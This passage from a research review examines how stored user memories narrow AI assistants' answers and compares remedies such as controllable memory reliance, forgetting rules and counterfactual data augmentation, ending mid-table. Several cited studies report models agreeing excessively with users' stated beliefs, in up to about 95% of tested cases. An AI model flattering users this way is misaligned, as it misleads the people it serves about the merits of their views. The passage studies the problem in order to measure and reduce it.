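These results are useful for keeping a medical note out of a work email, but they provide little evidence about narrowing, which Hannoon and colleagues did not measure. Sorting works best when the memory and the request clearly belong to different areas of life, but the preferences that narrow an answer usually belong to the same area as the request. A love of Italian food, for example, would be filed with the user's other tastes, where a model would search when asked for help with a dinner. Sorting had almost no effect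 on excessive agreement, with failure rates of around 95% in every format.

### Training a model to follow a set level of reliance

The most drastic remedy is to change the model itself. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SteeM, short for Steerable Memory Agent. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained models to use more or less memory depending on what the user wants, and presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They argue that only the user knows how much history suits a task. A researcher may want an assistant to respect every earlier decision on a project one day and to review the project with fresh eyes the next.

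To get long histories, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent research and tutoring projects one event at a time, along with documents that changed as the work progressed, such as experiment reports. They then wrote requests to plan, revise, criticise or explain something in the project. They paired each request with a memory containing the user's goals and preferences, a summary of relevant past sessions and a summary of the current one. This produced more than 10,000 pairs, and they set aside 1,000 for testing.

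A language model rated how much each answer relied on the memory, from 1 (essentially no use of it) to 5 (follows it closely). People who compared pairs of answers largely agreed with the ratings about which relied more on the memory, especially when the two scores were far apart.

Tian and colleagues first tried to control reliance on memory by telling Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to rely on it a little, a moderate amount or a lot. Most answers scored 4 or 5 for reliance regardless of the instruction, and moving from the low to the high instruction changed the scores only slightly. They call this persistent reliance "memory anchoring".

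This seems to conflict with Hannoon and colleagues' tests, where a strict instruction halved leakage. The results probably differ because the tests involve different kinds of memory. A model can leave out a note about the user's health when the request is about work. In SteeM's tests, the memory describes the project under discussion, so the model has to set aside relevant material to give a fresh answer. This is closer to the situation in which memory narrows answers.

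Memory anchoring also made it hard to collect training examples, because few answers showed low reliance even when the request called for it. Tian and colleagues got around this by changing the requests to fit the answers:

1. A language model playing the user rewrote each request to hint at a target level of reliance, without stating the number.
2. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B wrote candidate answers, and the judge scored how much each one relied on memory.
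3. The simulated user rewrote the original request again, this time to match the score that the answer had actually received. An answer that scored 4 when the target was 1 thus became a good example of how to respond to a request for level 4.
4. The researchers kept the best answers according to a set of quality criteria and a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers roughly as people would.

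They used the resulting 7,000 examples to fine-tune Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which means training the models further to reproduce those answers. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 other requests followed. In this stage, the model writes several answers to each request, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If $D(y)$ is the reliance score of answer $y$ and $p$ is the target, the reward is

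$$R = -\lvert D(y) - p \rvert + R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{general}}$$

The first term is the distance between the answer's reliance score and the target. If the target is 1, an answer with a score of 5 loses four points, while an equally good answer with a score of 2 loses one. $R_{\text{task}}$ is a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the answer does the task, and $R_{\text{general}}$ is a reward model's score for overall quality.

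The table shows the average distance from the target on the test requests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Request that hints at the target | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Explicit description of the target added | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| SteeM after fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| SteeM after reinforcement learning | 1.19 | 1.13 |

SteeM's small models came closer to the target than GPT-5 (average error 1.40) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.44), and most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. But their average error was still large, at more than one level on a five-level scale. If the targets were spread evenly, a model whose answers always scored 3 would do about as well, with an average error of 1.2. The average alone therefore does not prove that users can control the model, but the scores at each target are better evidence. The untrained model's answers clustered at 4 and 5 whatever the target, while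 SteeM's moved towards the requested level. The improvement also carried over to medicine and the humanities, which were not in the training data.

SteeM hardly reduced answer quality. A reward model scored its answers about the same as the original models' answers, and sometimes slightly higher. The effect on AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions, was minimal. Tian and colleagues also trained a version that used five fixed labels, from "Minimal" to "Maximal", instead of natural wording. That version followed the target slightly better but did significantly worse on AlpacaEval.

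They also compared SteeM with masking, in which a simulated user hides some memories before the model answers. A language model judging the answers chose SteeM's more often. Masking controls which memories the model receives but not how closely the model follows them, and it can hide a constraint that the answer must meet.

SteeM comes closest to addressing the cause of narrowing, but Tian and colleagues did not measure whether it makes answers more varied. Their best evidence is one example in which a user asked for new ideas to improve a method for training models. The original model's answer mostly repeated the existing plan with small additions, while SteeM's answer included larger changes, such as moving to the next stage when progress justified it. A proper test would collect many answers to the same request at level 1 and compare their entropy with that of answers written without memory.

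SteeM also depends on users signalling how much history they want. The researcher who asks for fresh eyes knows there is an earlier plan to depart from, but someone who asks for a dinner idea may not suspect that an old chat is shaping the answer.

### Learning from people's preferences

Training of this kind needs a reliable way to score answers, but automatic judges are a poor substitute for users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, collected about 1,000 judgements from 87 people on answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories and one without any. The table shows which answer people preferred under three instructions about memory.

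| Instruction about memory | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use it where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory gave no clear advantage even with the cautious instruction, and people liked it less the harder the assistant tried to use it. For each person, the researchers chose the 15 requests out of 100 whose answers memory changed most, so these percentages do not describe everyday requests.

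Automatic judges favoured memory much more than people did. Among pairs with a clear human preference, people chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used reward model, chose it 81.1% of the time when it was given the person's memories. Skywork agreed with people in only 52.9% of pairs, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the answer without memory. Tian and colleagues used the same reward model to check SteeM's answer quality, so their scores do not show whether users would like the answers.

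The researchers then trained their own model to predict people's choices. A language model studied examples of these choices and proposed features that might explain them, 12 in one run. If $\mathbf{x}$ lists how the two answers compare on each feature, the probability that a person prefers the answer with memory is

$$P(\text{memory preferred}) = \sigma(b + \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x})$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences for people left out of the training data, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. There may be little room for improvement, because ten participants who repeated some of their judgements three days later picked the same side 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong.

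The two largest weights were for the number of headings and the length of the answer, both unrelated to memory. People tended to prefer more headings and longer answers. The next largest weights were for how relevant the memories were to the request and whether the evidence justified the answer's assumptions about the user, with unwarranted assumptions counting against it. The researchers have not yet trained an assistant on this reward, but one trained on it could learn to write longer answers with more headings as well as to use memory more carefully.

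None of these five features concerns the range of options. The participants saw both answers side by side, so they could have noticed when the answer with memory lacked a good suggestion that the other included, but they recorded only an overall preference. If they had also marked the suggestions they were glad to see in each answer, the study could have measured how often the answer with memory left out something they wanted.

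## Controlled forgetting

In controlled forgetting, an assistant deliberately deletes, fades or withholds stored information about a user according to a stated rule. An assistant that only uses this information less still keeps it, and an old remark can resurface whenever a request resembles it. In Jiang and colleagues' test of expired interests, GPT-5.5 with mem0 still relied on the old interest about half the time.

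### Ways to forget

Suppose the host who loved Italian food no longer likes it. The assistant could delete its note of that preference, removing it from all later answers, or fade the note by giving it less weight each month. It could have avoided the problem by not saving the note on the evidence of one good meal. It could also withhold the note from one conversation, as in a temporary chat, and use it again afterwards. SteeM's lowest setting aims for a similar fresh start, although the model still receives the notes.

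Withholding a note is easy to undo. Fading is also easy to undo until the system drops the note altogether. Deletion is meant to be permanent, but if the assistant keeps the original chat, a background process that summarises old chats could write the same note again.

All of these methods act on a store outside the model. Removing data from a trained model, known as machine unlearning, is harder. If a company trained a model on the March chat, that chat, like the rest of the training data, slightly changed many of the model's parameters. Deleting the note doesn't reverse those changes. To be certain of removing the chat's influence, the company would have to retrain the model without it, and methods that need less computation only approximate that result. The company would still have to delete the note separately.

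The right method also depends on why the user wants something forgotten. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes memory records that hold a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its current status. The status separates three things a user might mean. "I never said I liked Italian food" corrects a mistake. "I've gone off pasta" changes a preference, though the meal in March still happened. "Stop bringing up my diet" limits the use of information that may well be true. Deletion suits only the first, because the other two require the assistant to remember something new, either the dislike of pasta or the request not to mention the diet.

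### Fading by half-life

The simplest fading rule gives each mention of a preference a weight that halves at regular intervals:

$$w = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $t$ is the age of the mention and $h$ is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, a mention counts for half after a month and an eighth after three months.

Suppose a user mentioned Italian food 20 times 90 days ago and Thai food three times yesterday. Without fading, Italian food makes up 20 of 23 mentions, or 87%. With a 30-day half-life, the Italian mentions weigh $20 \times 2^{-3} = 2.5$ and the Thai ones $3 \times 2^{-1/30} = 2.93$, so the Italian share drops to 46%. The table shows how the result changes with the half-life. Its last column gives the entropy of the user's record, where one bit means an even split between the two cuisines.

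| Half-life | Italian share | Entropy of the record |
|---|---|---|
| No fading | 87% | 0.56 bits |
| 180 days | 83% | 0.67 bits |
| 90 days | 77% | 0.78 bits |
| 30 days | 46% | 1.00 bits |
| 14 days | 8% | 0.39 bits |
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

A half-life of a week produces a more one-sided record than no fading. The user who seemed devoted to Italian food now seems devoted to Thai food because of three remarks. Fading can therefore replace one narrow profile with another. The half-life that balances this user's record would also be wrong for someone who talks about food more or less often.

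Fading also does nothing to the balance between old preferences unless something new comes in. If the user stops talking about food, both weights shrink at the same rate and the Italian share stays at 46%. A user who has only ever mentioned Italian food keeps a share of 100% indefinitely. To prevent this, a designer can add a fixed weight $b$ for having no known preference:

$$\text{Italian share} = \frac{w_{\text{Italian}}}{w_{\text{Italian}} + w_{\text{Thai}} + b}$$

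With $b = 5$ and no Thai mentions, 20 fresh Italian mentions give Italian a share of 80%, which falls to 33% after 90 days. The rest isn't assigned to any cuisine, so the assistant can suggest something else, such as a tagine. Deleting a note once its weight falls below a threshold has a similar effect, but all at once.

### MemoryBank's forgetting curve

*MemoryBank* (2023), one of the memory systems that Tan and colleagues later tested, takes its rule from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who measured in the 1880s how quickly people forget what they have learned. Retention $R$ falls with time $t$ at a rate that depends on the memory's strength $S$:

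$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

This is the half-life rule with $h = S \ln 2$, except that the half-life grows with use. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system in which a memory's strength $S$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the system uses the memory, which also resets the clock to zero. The system measures time in days and deletes memories whose retention falls below a threshold. A new memory therefore has a half-life of about 17 hours, and one used nine times has a half-life of about a week.

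The stated aim of *MemoryBank*'s forgetting rule is to make an AI companion more natural. The rule may do little against narrowing, because it keeps preferences that repeatedly shape answers and can discard rarely used facts that could matter a great deal. Suppose the host mentions a love of Italian food and an allergy to penicillin on the same day, then asks for a dinner idea on each of the next nine days. Each request retrieves the note about Italian food, raising its strength to 10 by the ninth. After a week's holiday, its retention is still $e^{-0.7}$, or 50%. No dinner request retrieves the allergy, so with a deletion threshold of 5%, the assistant would lose it after three days.

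*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) changes how a memory gains strength:

$$S = \max\left(S_{\min},\; \alpha \log(1+a) + \beta\iota + \gamma_c\gamma + \delta\varepsilon\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of times the system has used the memory, $\iota$ its importance, $\gamma$ the number of times it has been confirmed and $\varepsilon$ its emotional weight. The other symbols are constants. Because the first term is logarithmic, it only doubles when uses rise from nine to 99, whereas strength in *MemoryBank* would rise from 10 to 100. An often-used preference therefore has less of an advantage, and a high importance score makes the system slower to forget an allergy.

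A larger $S$ only delays forgetting, though, because the system treats a memory as forgotten once its retention reaches 5%, which happens after about $3S$. An allergy remains just as dangerous when nobody has mentioned it for a while. A safer design would exempt constraints such as allergies from fading and apply the curve only to tastes, provided the assistant can tell the two apart.

Another variation, described in *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), adjusts a memory's strength according to how the user reacts to an answer based on it. Approval strengthens the memory, a rebuttal weakens it, and if the user doesn't react, it fades as usual. This would help a user who objects to repeated pasta suggestions. But a user who enjoys the lasagne would strengthen the memory about Italian food, which could narrow later suggestions further.

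Tan and colleagues compare memory systems but do not isolate the effect of *MemoryBank*'s forgetting curve. The tests of the embedded companion did not simulate the passage of time, so forgetting did not affect its scores.

### Moving averages in PAMU

Instead of fading separate notes, an assistant can keep a running estimate of each preference. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, published at ACL, do this with two averages. The method, PAMU, scores each turn of a conversation for tone, emotion, length, density of information and formality. For a score $p_t$ at turn $t$, it calculates

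$$\text{SW}_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t} p_i, \qquad \text{EMA}_t = \beta\,\text{EMA}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,p_t$$

The sliding-window average (SW) covers only the last $W$ turns. The exponential moving average (EMA) includes every turn, but multiplies each earlier turn's weight by $\beta$ with every new turn. PAMU combines them as $\lambda\,\text{SW}_t + (1-\lambda)\,\text{EMA}_t$ and turns the result into an instruction, such as to answer in a humorous and brief style.

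In the paper's example, a user asks for something short and funny, then asks a serious question about quantum computing. The length score over five turns is 0.18, 0.16, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.69. With a window of three turns and $\beta = 0.8$, the short-term average ends at 0.62 and the long-term average at 0.40. A large gap suggests the preference has changed. PAMU divides the gap by a measure of how much the two averages normally vary, and updates its instruction when the result passes a threshold.

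Sun, Zhang and Zeng added PAMU to four memory systems and tested them on the LoCoMo conversations that Hu and colleagues also used. On questions about time, PAMU raised F1, which measures how well an answer's words match a reference answer, by 2 to 7 points in all eight combinations of model and memory system. On the other questions, F1 changed by less than two points, and no change was significant. The models were small and old, including LLaMA-7B. F1 is also a poor measure for this purpose, because matching a reference answer does not show that the assistant has kept up with what a user wants. The direct evidence that PAMU helps an assistant keep up comes from one five-turn conversation that the researchers wrote themselves, where human ratings of style consistency rose from 35% to 94%.

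PAMU tracks the writing style a user prefers, not the subjects or options they like, so it would not move the host from lasagne to tagine. The same averages could in principle track cuisines. But PAMU measures length and density from the assistant's own replies, so its record of the user's preferences partly reflects the assistant's own habits. Tracking cuisines this way would recreate the loop in which an assistant learns from dinners it suggested.

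### Learning what not to store

An assistant has less to forget later if it stores fewer notes, and memory systems store a lot that the user never endorsed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested conversations in which the user explicitly accepted a proposal, went along with it or did not take it up. One memory system, LangMem, recorded the proposal as a general preference in 79% of cases where the user merely went along with it and 77% of cases where the user did not take it up. mem0 and MemOS rarely did this when the user merely went along. The test had only 40 events per condition, so small differences mean little, but 77% is too high to be explained by chance.

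Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMem*, let the user's feedback shape the rules for writing. An ordinary system extracts memories from a batch of conversation $C$. AdaMem also supplies a policy $P$, a short text about what this user wants remembered in this context, and revises the policy from the history $H$ of later questions and corrections:

$$\mathcal{M}_i = E(C_i, P), \qquad P_{j+1} = U(P_j, H_j)$$

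$E$ is the language model that extracts memories, and $U$ is the one that updates the policy. For example, a user might want to keep a manager's final decisions, but only the technical conclusions and key numbers from a colleague.

The researchers tested AdaMem on five invented stories, each covering ten weeks of conversations with six people. At the end of every week, the assistant answered ten questions about facts the user wanted kept, and the user confirmed or corrected the answers. Averaged over two models and two kinds of feedback, AdaMem answered 84.35% of questions correctly and stored 364 items, while mem0 answered 80.0% correctly and stored 402.

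The gain looks less certain in a larger test. When the user stated what to remember and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the extraction, AdaMem's advantage was 9 points in the five stories but only 1.45 points in 20 new ones, with a margin of error that included zero. When a different judge scored the new stories, the advantage was 1.55 points, which was barely statistically significant.

AdaMem is also much better at keeping things than at leaving them out. With explicit feedback, agreement between its written policies and the user's wishes rose from 53% in the first week to 95% in the tenth. Yet the model that applied those policies left out only 20.1% of the material planted as distraction, compared with 10.9% for mem0. Chen and colleagues call this the learning-to-execution gap. Similarly, when Tian and colleagues clearly instructed models to rely less on memory, the models' behavior changed only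 a little.

A more selective memory might not widen answers even if the policy worked perfectly. The host may want the assistant to remember a love of Italian food, and AdaMem would then store it more reliably. An assistant given the complete conversations answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, well above AdaMem, so forgetting nothing was best for accuracy alone. That is possible only while the history fits in the model's context.

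### Changes that users don't announce

Fading rules use age as a sign that a preference is out of date, but preferences often change because of events in the user's life. *HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect these changes. It simulated 360 users over six months, with about 4,300 turns of conversation each. Life events changed some of a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event without saying what they now preferred. The model then received the whole history and had to pick the most suitable of five replies. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference.

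Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 38% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among the four wrong replies at random.

Some of the difficulty comes from the test. A question was kept only if five models got it wrong without the history, so a model that made poor use of the history would tend to score below chance. Models also did badly on preferences that had not changed, averaging 28.9%, compared with 26.0% on those that had. The majority answer of three human annotators was right for only 56% to 64% of questions.

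One printed example suggests why. In September, a restaurant owner who needs support after a breakup likes storytelling. By December, after a fire, a heritage award and a decision to run for city council, she is supposed to prefer step-by-step plans. It isn't obvious that a council campaign would change her preference this way, and the reply marked as correct compares her to the Liberty Bell and offers a seven-second mantra instead of a step-by-step plan.

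The evidence that old preferences bias models toward outdated replies is stronger than the evidence for the low scores, because the bias appeared in every model and every variation of the test. It was stronger when the preference was recent. When the question came within 14 days of the original statement, models chose the outdated reply in 47.7% of their errors. A 30-day half-life would not help here, since a two-week-old preference would still have 72% of its weight. The assistant would have to connect the event to the preference and revise the preference.

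A later study of nine models apparently found a much larger failure with clearer questions. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), the models followed a stated change almost perfectly but an implied one only 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, while people managed 93.3%. Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 points, but also made models override users' explicit preferences. Because these figures come from a second-hand summary written by an AI model, *HORIZONBENCH* is the firmer evidence, even though its gap is smaller. If the framing effect holds up, the low scores are also a weaker guide to how assistants behave in everyday chats than they appear.

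### Leaving memories unused

Withholding memories avoids losing them permanently, but the assistant has to decide each time which ones to leave out. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PersistBench*, the test that Hannoon and colleagues later used for their sorted notes. Across 18 models, memories from an unrelated area of life affected the answer in a median of 53% of cases, from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The researchers searched for pairs of memories and requests that made models fail, so these rates describe hard cases. When they replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, failures were two to twelve times rarer.

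Models often treated other people in similar situations as if they shared the user's traits and history. This happened in 45.1% of the cases built around that risk, and the same failure applies directly to the dinner for six.

Pulipaka and colleagues then withheld every memory whose similarity to the request was below a threshold. The table gives average failure rates without a threshold and with a strict one.

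| Failure | No threshold | Similarity of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated memories affect the answer | 50% | 0% |
| Excessive agreement with the user's beliefs | 88% | 14% |
| Helpful memory not used properly | 20% | 97% |

The strict rule almost amounts to switching memory off, so users would have to restate their allergy, budget or unfinished thesis in nearly every chat. Having a language model choose the memories was less drastic. It cut leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use a helpful memory from 19% to 27%, but barely affected excessive agreement.

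Models can also limit leakage without forgetting. Claude Opus 4.5 received every memory, and unrelated ones affected 18% of its answers, while it failed to use a helpful memory properly in only 2%. Across the 18 models, leakage and failure to use helpful memories were only weakly related, so a model can improve on one without getting equally worse on the other.

An assistant that keeps a fact may not use it, either. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested whether assistants act on preferences they can recall, and even the best systems acted on no more than two thirds of them. An assistant may keep a record of an allergy and still suggest a dish containing the allergen, so users with serious allergies should mention them again, whatever forgetting rule the assistant follows.

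### Whether forgetting widens answers

The longest record of experiments with forgetting comes from recommender systems. Many of these use matrix factorisation, which gives each user $u$ and each item $i$ a list of numbers, $\mathbf{p}_u$ and $\mathbf{q}_i$, and predicts the user's rating as

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mathbf{p}_u^\top \mathbf{q}_i$$

A system that learns from a continuous stream of ratings updates its model of each user's tastes as each rating arrives. *Forgetting Methods for Incremental Matrix Factorization in Recommender Systems* (Matuszyk, Silva and colleagues, 2015) presents five ways for such a system to forget, which improved its predictions on eight datasets. Forgetting helped because some of the old ratings no longer described the user.

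In a doctoral thesis that proposes eleven forgetting strategies, Matuszyk stresses that obsolete information is not necessarily old. A search for a colleague's leaving present is obsolete within a week, while a penicillin allergy from childhood is still current. (Other recommenders try to subtract the influence of outdated user features with a causal model instead of deleting the data.)

A recommender can make better predictions without offering more variety. If it forgets last year's westerns and correctly predicts this month's crime dramas, its list may be just as narrow. Assistants also have far less data. A stream of ratings can lose a few hundred entries and still describe a person's taste, whereas an assistant may have only one note on the subject.

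The tests of PAMU and AdaMem did not measure the range of answers either, nor did *PersistBench*. Tan and colleagues' experiment provides indirect evidence, because their condition without memory amounts to forgetting everything, and this restores the variety that the five memory systems removed. Partial forgetting is less promising. With mem0, retrieving one fact reduced the number of different answers about as much as retrieving 20. If that one fact is the love of Italian food, deleting the other 19 would probably change little.

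Forgetting the wrong things might even make answers narrower. In the same study, unrelated conversations in the history reduced the narrowing. A rule that keeps often-used preferences and deletes everything else would undo that benefit. *MemoryBank*'s forgetting curve leans in this direction, because using a memory makes it less likely to be forgotten.

Researchers could test this directly by repeating Tan and colleagues' comparison using a user's full memory, a faded version and a version with the relevant preference deleted. They would also have to check that the answers still took account of the user's allergies and other constraints, since a memory that had lost those would also score well on variety.

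### Outgrowing one's record

People also have reasons to want forgetting that are unrelated to better answers. In *Delete* (2009), the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that people used to forget by default, because keeping and finding records took effort, and that digital storage has made remembering the default. One of the book's cases is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist whom US border officials turned away in 2006 after finding an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. With only human memory to rely on, people would have forgotten both the drug use and the person he was then. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people choose an expiry date for their information when they save it.

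The argument partly applies to assistants. Someone who spent a bad year as a student asking about anxiety and cheap meals may be a confident professional three years later, and would not want career advice based on that year. The old record matters even if nobody else sees it, because it affects which possibilities the person hears about. The models in *HORIZONBENCH* tended to keep using an old preference even when the history contained the event that had changed it, so users can't count on an assistant to update by itself.

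But Feldmar was harmed by officials who used the record against him, while an assistant normally uses its notes on the user's behalf. The user can often read and correct those notes, which Feldmar could not do at the border. The argument therefore supports letting people delete what they like more strongly than it supports automatic fading, which removes information whether or not the person has moved on from it.

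Expiry dates also require people to guess how long something will stay true. An assistant could instead watch for signs that a user has changed, but it would then have to record more of the user's life to know what to forget. Not everyone who has changed wants the assistant to forget their past, either. Someone who stopped drinking ten years ago may want the assistant to remember this and never suggest wine with dinner.

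## Counterfactual augmentation

Forgetting removes some of a system's history. A researcher can also change that history to see what the system would have offered. For example, would the assistant still suggest lasagne for Saturday if the host had once praised a Thai meal instead of an Italian one? This question is counterfactual because it asks about something that did not happen.

Counterfactual augmentation supplements a system's training data or input with histories or profiles that a user might have had, so that the system relies less on the actual one. Researchers also compare actual and counterfactual versions to test whether a trait drives an answer, and to correct a recommender's scores just before it recommends anything. Most of the training and correction methods below come from recommender systems.

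A researcher can easily find out what an assistant would have done by changing the note and running the assistant again. The host's reaction to a different suggestion can't be tested this way, so it is always an estimate. Methods that depend on such estimates need more scrutiny.

### Reversing a preference

In PRISK, the test that also counted lost options, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B, and had the assistant answer again. They did this for questions on which models tend to drop a neutral view and side with the user. The new answer took the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. This is better causal evidence than PRISK's comparison of age or gender groups, because those groups' profiles differed in many ways at once.

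The researchers also took 1,000 questions that had produced excessive agreement and tested each with the details of 20 users. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the users got an answer that agreed too readily. For only 5.5%, a quarter of the users or fewer got such an answer. The two results are consistent, since the models tended to agree with whoever was asking and the stated preference determined which side they took.

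The reversal measured how models follow opinions, not how much they narrow answers. Suppose an assistant suggests lasagne eight times out of ten to a user who loves Italian food, and green curry eight times out of ten to one who loves Thai food. Swapping the preference changes the answer, which shows that the preference drives it, but the two sets of answers are equally narrow.

Such checks seem to be uncommon in research on assistants. Wang and colleagues compared PRISK with 11 other tests and studies of personalisation or sycophancy, and judged that one had a partial counterfactual check and the other ten had none.

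### Training on invented histories

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next choice from the order of their past choices. It has little data to learn from because each user tries only a tiny fraction of the available items. Invented histories can fill some of the gaps in that data. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) frames the underlying question as what a user would have decided if the system had shown a different item.

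*Counterfactual Data-Augmented Sequential Recommendation* (2021) uses two models for this. A sampler invents new histories, and an anchor model trains on both the real and the invented ones and makes the final recommendations. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the sampler's rule. If user $u$ chose items $t_1,\dots,t_l$ and then $t_{l+1}$, the sampler replaces the item at position $d$ with the most similar item $a$ that changes its prediction:

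$$\min_{a \in C} \lVert \mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{e}_{t_d} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad t_{l+1} \neq \arg\max_{t}\, S(t \mid u, t_1,\dots,a,\dots,t_l)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is an item's embedding, $C$ is the set of possible replacements and $S$ is the sampler's score for each possible next item.

Suppose the host cooked carbonara, lasagne and mushroom risotto, then saltimbocca. If seafood risotto replaces the mushroom risotto, the prediction is still saltimbocca, so the sampler rejects the change. If paella, another rice dish, replaces it, the prediction changes to a Spanish omelette. The history with paella, followed by the omelette, becomes a new training example. *Counterfactual Collaborative Reasoning* (2023), which changes users' recorded reactions to items instead of the items, explains that such examples are useful because they are difficult, since a slight change in the history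 leads to a different choice.

The method is designed to improve predictions from sparse data rather than to increase variety, and it may not increase it much. The sampler learned from the same records as any other recommender, so the dinners it generates follow associations already in those records.

A related method could even increase narrowing. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes how CauseRec sorts a user's past items into dispensable and indispensable ones. It replaces dispensable items at random to make histories that should still represent the same user, and indispensable items to make histories that should not. A recommender trained this way should give less weight to a stray choice and more to a core taste. In an assistant, that might stop a single remark about Pat Metheny from dominating the answers, but it would give a real love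 of Italian food more influence over them.

*Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) addresses narrowing more directly, because it replaces items in the record of what the system recommended and has a simulated user react to the new ones. One version picks the recommendations at random to avoid the biases of earlier recommenders. However, the simulated user is a model with much the same design as the recommender. If the records contain no reaction to anything like a tagine, neither model can reliably predict how the user would react to one.

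### Removing and copying real examples

Developers can also change the training data without inventing new data. Anand, Yang and Zhao (2021), in *Mitigating Filter Bubbles within Deep Recommender Systems*, did this with viewing records from the live-video site Twitch. They kept 2,000 users and about 1,740 streamers, and grouped the streamers into communities with overlapping audiences. They then trained a small neural network to predict which streamer a user would watch next.

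The analysis focused on two kinds of training example, both starting with a viewing history in the least varied eighth of all histories. In a "filter bubble" example, the user next watched a streamer from the community that already dominated their history. In a "breaking bubble" example, the user next watched a streamer from a community they had not watched before.

To estimate how much a training example $z'$ affects the prediction for another example $z$, they adapted a method called TracIn. At a saved stage of training with parameters $w$ and learning rate $\eta$, the influence is

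$$\eta\, \nabla \ell(w,z)\cdot\nabla \ell(w,z')$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows which way the parameters would have to change to alter the error. If the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point the same way, learning from $z'$ also reduces the error on $z$, and the influence is positive.

Breaking-bubble examples had an average influence of 0.064 on other examples of the same kind, while random examples had almost none. Filter-bubble examples had an influence of 0.0035 on each other, hardly more than the 0.0031 for random examples. The paper still describes the influence of filter-bubble examples as high and gives this as a reason to remove them.

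The researchers retrained the network ten times on each version of the data. The diversity score in the table is the chance that two recommendations come from different communities. (The paper's definition says the same community, but it treats higher scores as more varied.)

| Training data | Next streamer among the top ten | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0% | 0.156 |
| Random eighth removed | 45.8% | 0.172 |
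| Filter-bubble examples removed | 46.5% | 0.176 |
| Random eighth copied | 47.0% | 0.162 |
| Breaking-bubble examples copied | 47.1% | 0.256 |
| Filter-bubble removed and breaking-bubble copied | 43.7% | 0.309 |

Removing filter-bubble examples raised diversity by 12.8%, but removing random examples raised it nearly as much. Copying the breaking-bubble examples raised diversity by 64.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Doing both almost doubled diversity but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

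The copied examples are real cases of people trying something new, so they avoid implausible histories. But the experiment used one simple network and data from one site, and nobody asked the viewers whether they would have liked the extra variety.

These training methods don't transfer directly to an assistant's memory, because stored notes don't change the model's parameters. A developer could still use the idea by training the model on examples in which a user with a known taste welcomes something else.

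### Subtracting the effect of a user's history

*User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) presents UCI, a method that corrects recommendations as they are made, without retraining the recommender. Users can ask, for example, for fewer recommendations typical of their age group or for more films of a certain kind.

Simply deleting the user's age has little effect. The recommender also has a list of numbers for each individual user, which it learned from that user's history, and this list still reflects the tastes that go with the age. UCI therefore calculates the score for item $i$ twice, once with the individual list, $f(u,i)$, and once without it, $f(\hat{u},i)$. The difference is the estimated effect of the history, and UCI subtracts a share $\alpha$ of it:

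$$f(u,i) - \alpha\,[f(u,i) - f(\hat{u},i)] = (1-\alpha)\,f(u,i) + \alpha\, f(\hat{u},i)$$

Suppose lasagne scores 0.9 with the host's history and 0.3 without it, while a tagine scores 0.7 and 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, lasagne drops to 0.60 and the tagine to 0.65, so the tagine ranks first. The paper describes the subtracted part as outdated, but the formula discounts the whole individual list, including tastes the user still has.

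The researchers tested UCI on records from 7,643 users of a video service, assuming that every user wanted to leave their age group's bubble. They added UCI to a standard recommender and to a neural version. The table compares UCI with re-ranking, which reorders recommendations to make them less alike. Recall is the share of a user's later choices that appeared among ten recommendations. The separation index is higher when different age groups receive different videos.

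| Recommender | Recall | Separation of age groups | Categories among ten videos |
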